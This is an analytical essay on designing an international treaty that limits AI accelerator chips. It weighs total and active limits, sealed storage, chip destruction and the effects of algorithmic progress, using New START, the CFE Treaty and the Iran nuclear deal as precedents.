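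| | Missile launcher | Powered place | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential to the activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible from outside when idle | Yes | Yes, if large | No |
| Other uses | Almost none | Many | Few |
| What slows an increase | Construction | Construction and electricity supply | Access to a few factories |

For a treaty between countries with different shortages, capping chips is better than capping the places to install them. Microsoft had more chips than its powered buildings could hold, whereas Chinese AI companies complain that they lack computing power. A cap on places would constrain a country in Microsoft's position but have little effect on one with buildings to spare.

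A 1990 treaty on tanks and artillery offers a simpler precedent than New START. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, known as CFE, gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal limits. RFE/RL (2023), a broadcaster funded by the US government, lists them:

| Equipment | Total limit for each alliance | Limit in active units | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 83% |
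| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 91% |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 85% |

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) counted the same objects, such as tanks, under both its total and active limits. A chip treaty could count chips the same way, whether stored or in use, and would not have to decide what corresponds to a launcher. CFE also required the alliances to keep equipment that was not in active units at designated permanent storage sites, and it limited how much they could store in certain areas. In the Odessa Military District, for example, the limit was 400 tanks and 500 pieces of artillery. A chip treaty could similarly limit the number of chips stored near large supplies of unused power.

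### Six ways to write the limits

Paired limits are one option among several. The table compares six designs, using an active limit of 1,000,000 and a total limit of 1,100,000 where a design includes them. The cost entries are judgements, because nobody seems to have measured how such limits would affect prices.

| Design | Surge from reserves | What inspectors must establish | Cost to ordinary users |
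|---|---|---|---|
| Active limit only | Unlimited | Which chips are on | Less capacity for AI services; spares are unrestricted |
| Total limit only | Up to the total limit, all of it lawful | How many chips exist | Spares and deliveries use up the allowance |
| Both limits | 100,000 above the active limit | How many chips exist and which are on | Slightly less capacity than under the total limit alone |
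| Active limit and a separate limit on reserves | 100,000, whatever the active number | How many chips exist and which are on | A power cut or weak demand could put an owner in breach |
| Sealed storage | As large as the store, but with warning | That seals are intact and no chips are missing | Owners wait for permission to use spares |
| Compulsory destruction of replaced chips | Smaller, though owners can still store new chips | That each old chip was destroyed | Lost resale income and fewer cheap used chips |

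A total limit works well on its own. If a country may own 1,100,000 H100-equivalents, adding an active limit of 1,000,000 reduces its everyday computing by about 9 per cent, but doesn't reduce what it could run after breaking the treaty. To enforce the active limit, inspectors would have to determine whether each rack was on or off and keep checking. New START's inspectors had an easier job because they dealt with a few hundred launchers that changed status slowly.

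An active limit close to the total achieves little. It is more useful when it is far below the total, as it would be if governments wanted to pause AI development without scrapping valuable equipment. If they set the active limit at 200,000 and left the total at 1,100,000, everyday computing would fall by more than four-fifths. But the reserve could reach 900,000, enough to finish the example run in about 16 days, so a wide gap makes the reserve dangerous unless something else restricts its use.

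A separate limit on reserves would stop them from growing as active use fell, but it would also cause accidental breaches. If a storm cut the power to 200,000 active chips, they would count as reserves and put their owner over a reserve limit of 100,000, even though the owner had done nothing. Rules for temporary outages could fix this, although owners might then claim outages indefinitely.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead limited spares by restricting production. Iran could make more of its basic centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, only if its stock of spares fell below 500. A rule like this suits equipment that wears out. In their draft, Scher and colleagues propose similar production limits that would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

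The Iran deal also used monitored storage on a large scale. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, Iran agreed to cut its basic centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, of which 5,060 would operate. The excess went into storage, which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored continuously. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* lists about 10,000 basic machines and 1,000 of a more advanced type in storage, all at Natanz, the plant where they had been installed. Roughly twice as many centrifuges were therefore in storage as in operation. Keeping them at the plant made them easy to watch, but also quicker to reinstall.

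Sealed storage would also make active chips easy to count, since their number would be the total minus the number under seal. A government could still break the seals, but this would give the other side a clear signal at the start of a surge, before the chips had been moved, installed and used for weeks or months.

Destroying chips provides more lasting assurance than sealing them, because inspectors have to return to check a seal but need to witness destruction only once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They left this out of their draft because they think monitoring can work and would preserve the benefits of existing AI. Destroying only replaced chips would have a much smaller effect. It would remove the cheapest source of reserves, but it would also deprive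 universities and small companies of old chips they might have bought.

A total limit alone is probably enough for a treaty meant to hold computing near its current level. Adding an active limit makes sense if the treaty is meant to cut active computing sharply and most of the reserve is under seal.

### Chips that are disabled but recoverable

A disabled chip should count in full toward the total limit until it is destroyed under supervision, but it should not count toward the active limit if inspectors can confirm that it cannot run. Removing recoverable equipment from the total count can lead to disputes, as it did under New START when Russia doubted that the conversion of American launch tubes would last.

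The CFE Treaty did not count decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal, according to *Article III*, a commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The MIRI draft does count decommissioned chips awaiting disposal, which is safer because a crate of accelerators declared decommissioned looks the same as a crate of working ones, and its owner may delay disposing of it.

Where the CFE Treaty required equipment to be destroyed, it specified how. One procedure for tanks, reproduced by FAS, required cutting the gun tube no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring, among other steps. A chip treaty would need an equally clear standard, perhaps crushing both the processor and its memory. The MIRI draft leaves the method to an annex that has not been written.

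Chips that keep running under a restriction should count as active, because they are still doing work. For example, a draft US export rule from early 2026 would have exempted some small installations from licensing if the buyer used software that prevented the chips from joining a larger cluster, according to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Chips built to run finished models rather than train new ones should also count as active. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such chips could likely be repurposed for training, and that future designs would have to be much worse at training to be a credible sign of restraint.

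Counting disabled chips in full toward the total limit may seem unfair to an owner who has spent money disabling them, although each one does free a place under the active limit. A treaty could instead count each as half a chip, or as some other fraction based on how long it would take to restore. But the parties would then have to agree on a recovery time for every method of disabling chips, and the owner would know far more than the inspectors about how to reverse each method.

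### Better algorithms and better chips

New START kept the same limits for fifteen years. A fixed limit on accelerators would become outdated much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year.

If that continued, the example's run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.7 × 10²⁶ after one year and 5.6 × 10²⁵ after two. The reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then complete it in 48 days after one year and 16 days after two. To keep the run at its original 145 days, negotiators would have to cut the reserve to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. The total limit would have to shrink just as fast to give the same protection against a country that used all its chips.

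Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. Such a jump could not be built into a schedule of annual reductions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an H100 as having three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the operations needed fall threefold each year, an ordinary computer could do what an H100 does now within about one to two years, and no practical treaty could count ordinary computers.

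The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting research on more efficient training. It also lets the head of its technical body lower some thresholds immediately for 30 days when delay would be dangerous, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change. A limit on holdings could use the same procedure, but companies would find it hard to plan around an allowance that might fall by two-thirds in a year. If research continued freely, paired limits would delay a break-out by a few years at most.

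Chip improvements are easier to handle. New START let each side replace old missiles with new ones, and a better missile in the same silo still counted as one. Under a limit in H100-equivalents, a more powerful chip would use up more of the allowance. A limit of one million would permit only about 400,000 of the Google chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Inspectors would have fewer chips to count, but each missing chip would represent more computing power, and a dangerous number would fit in fewer crates.

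### Civilian users, private owners and many countries

The United States emptied 50 missile silos without depriving anyone of an everyday service. Accelerators run chatbots, translation tools and scientific software for many people, so a tight active limit would ration those services. Scher and colleagues avoid this by allowing approved uses to continue on monitored chips, without capping the number of those chips. This restricts users less than a numerical limit does, but it requires inspectors to understand what each chip is doing. Owners may fear that inspections will expose their data and software. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that secure inspection methods, developed in advance, could reduce such concerns to a level that arms control has managed before.

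Governments also owned every launcher that New START counted, whereas companies own most accelerators. Each government would have to divide its national limit into company quotas, through licences, auctions or a fixed share for each owner, because otherwise one company's purchase could put the country in breach. Scher and colleagues see no need for governments to take over the chips, although owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger monitored data centres and use them remotely. They point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry, and that the US government can seize property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

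Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, think private ownership would make any AI treaty lopsided. They expect American companies would largely obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese organisations broke them. They say China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat.

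This is a good reason not to rely on each government to police its own companies, but a weaker objection to limits that foreign inspectors can check. A count of physical chips is easier to check than a promise about research. Checking is hardest for chips that China makes itself. If China refused to let inspectors into its factories, an American government would have little reason to accept a total limit.

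Unequal holdings would also make equal limits on accelerators harder to accept. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. Epoch AI puts the United States' share of recently added capacity at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent. On those shares, an equal limit at China's level would require the United States to give up about 86 per cent of its capacity, while one at the American level would let China grow sevenfold. New START's two parties began with forces of roughly similar size, so equal limits were much easier to accept.

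The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had more members than New START, so it gave each alliance the same total and limited any one country to about a third of the armaments in the area. Similar limits might work for blocs of countries that share computing, but the American share of accelerators is far above a third.

Countries can also use chips they do not hold. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. The US Commerce Department issued rules against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and their effect will depend on enforcement. The MIRI draft makes each government responsible for chips within its jurisdiction, so the rented capacity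 would count against the countries hosting the data centres.

Countries outside the treaty could buy or build chips without limit. MIRI replies that an agreement does not need every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect outsiders. Because so few places can make advanced chips, that is plausible for now, but a total limit would also depend heavily on Taiwan, the home of TSMC. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
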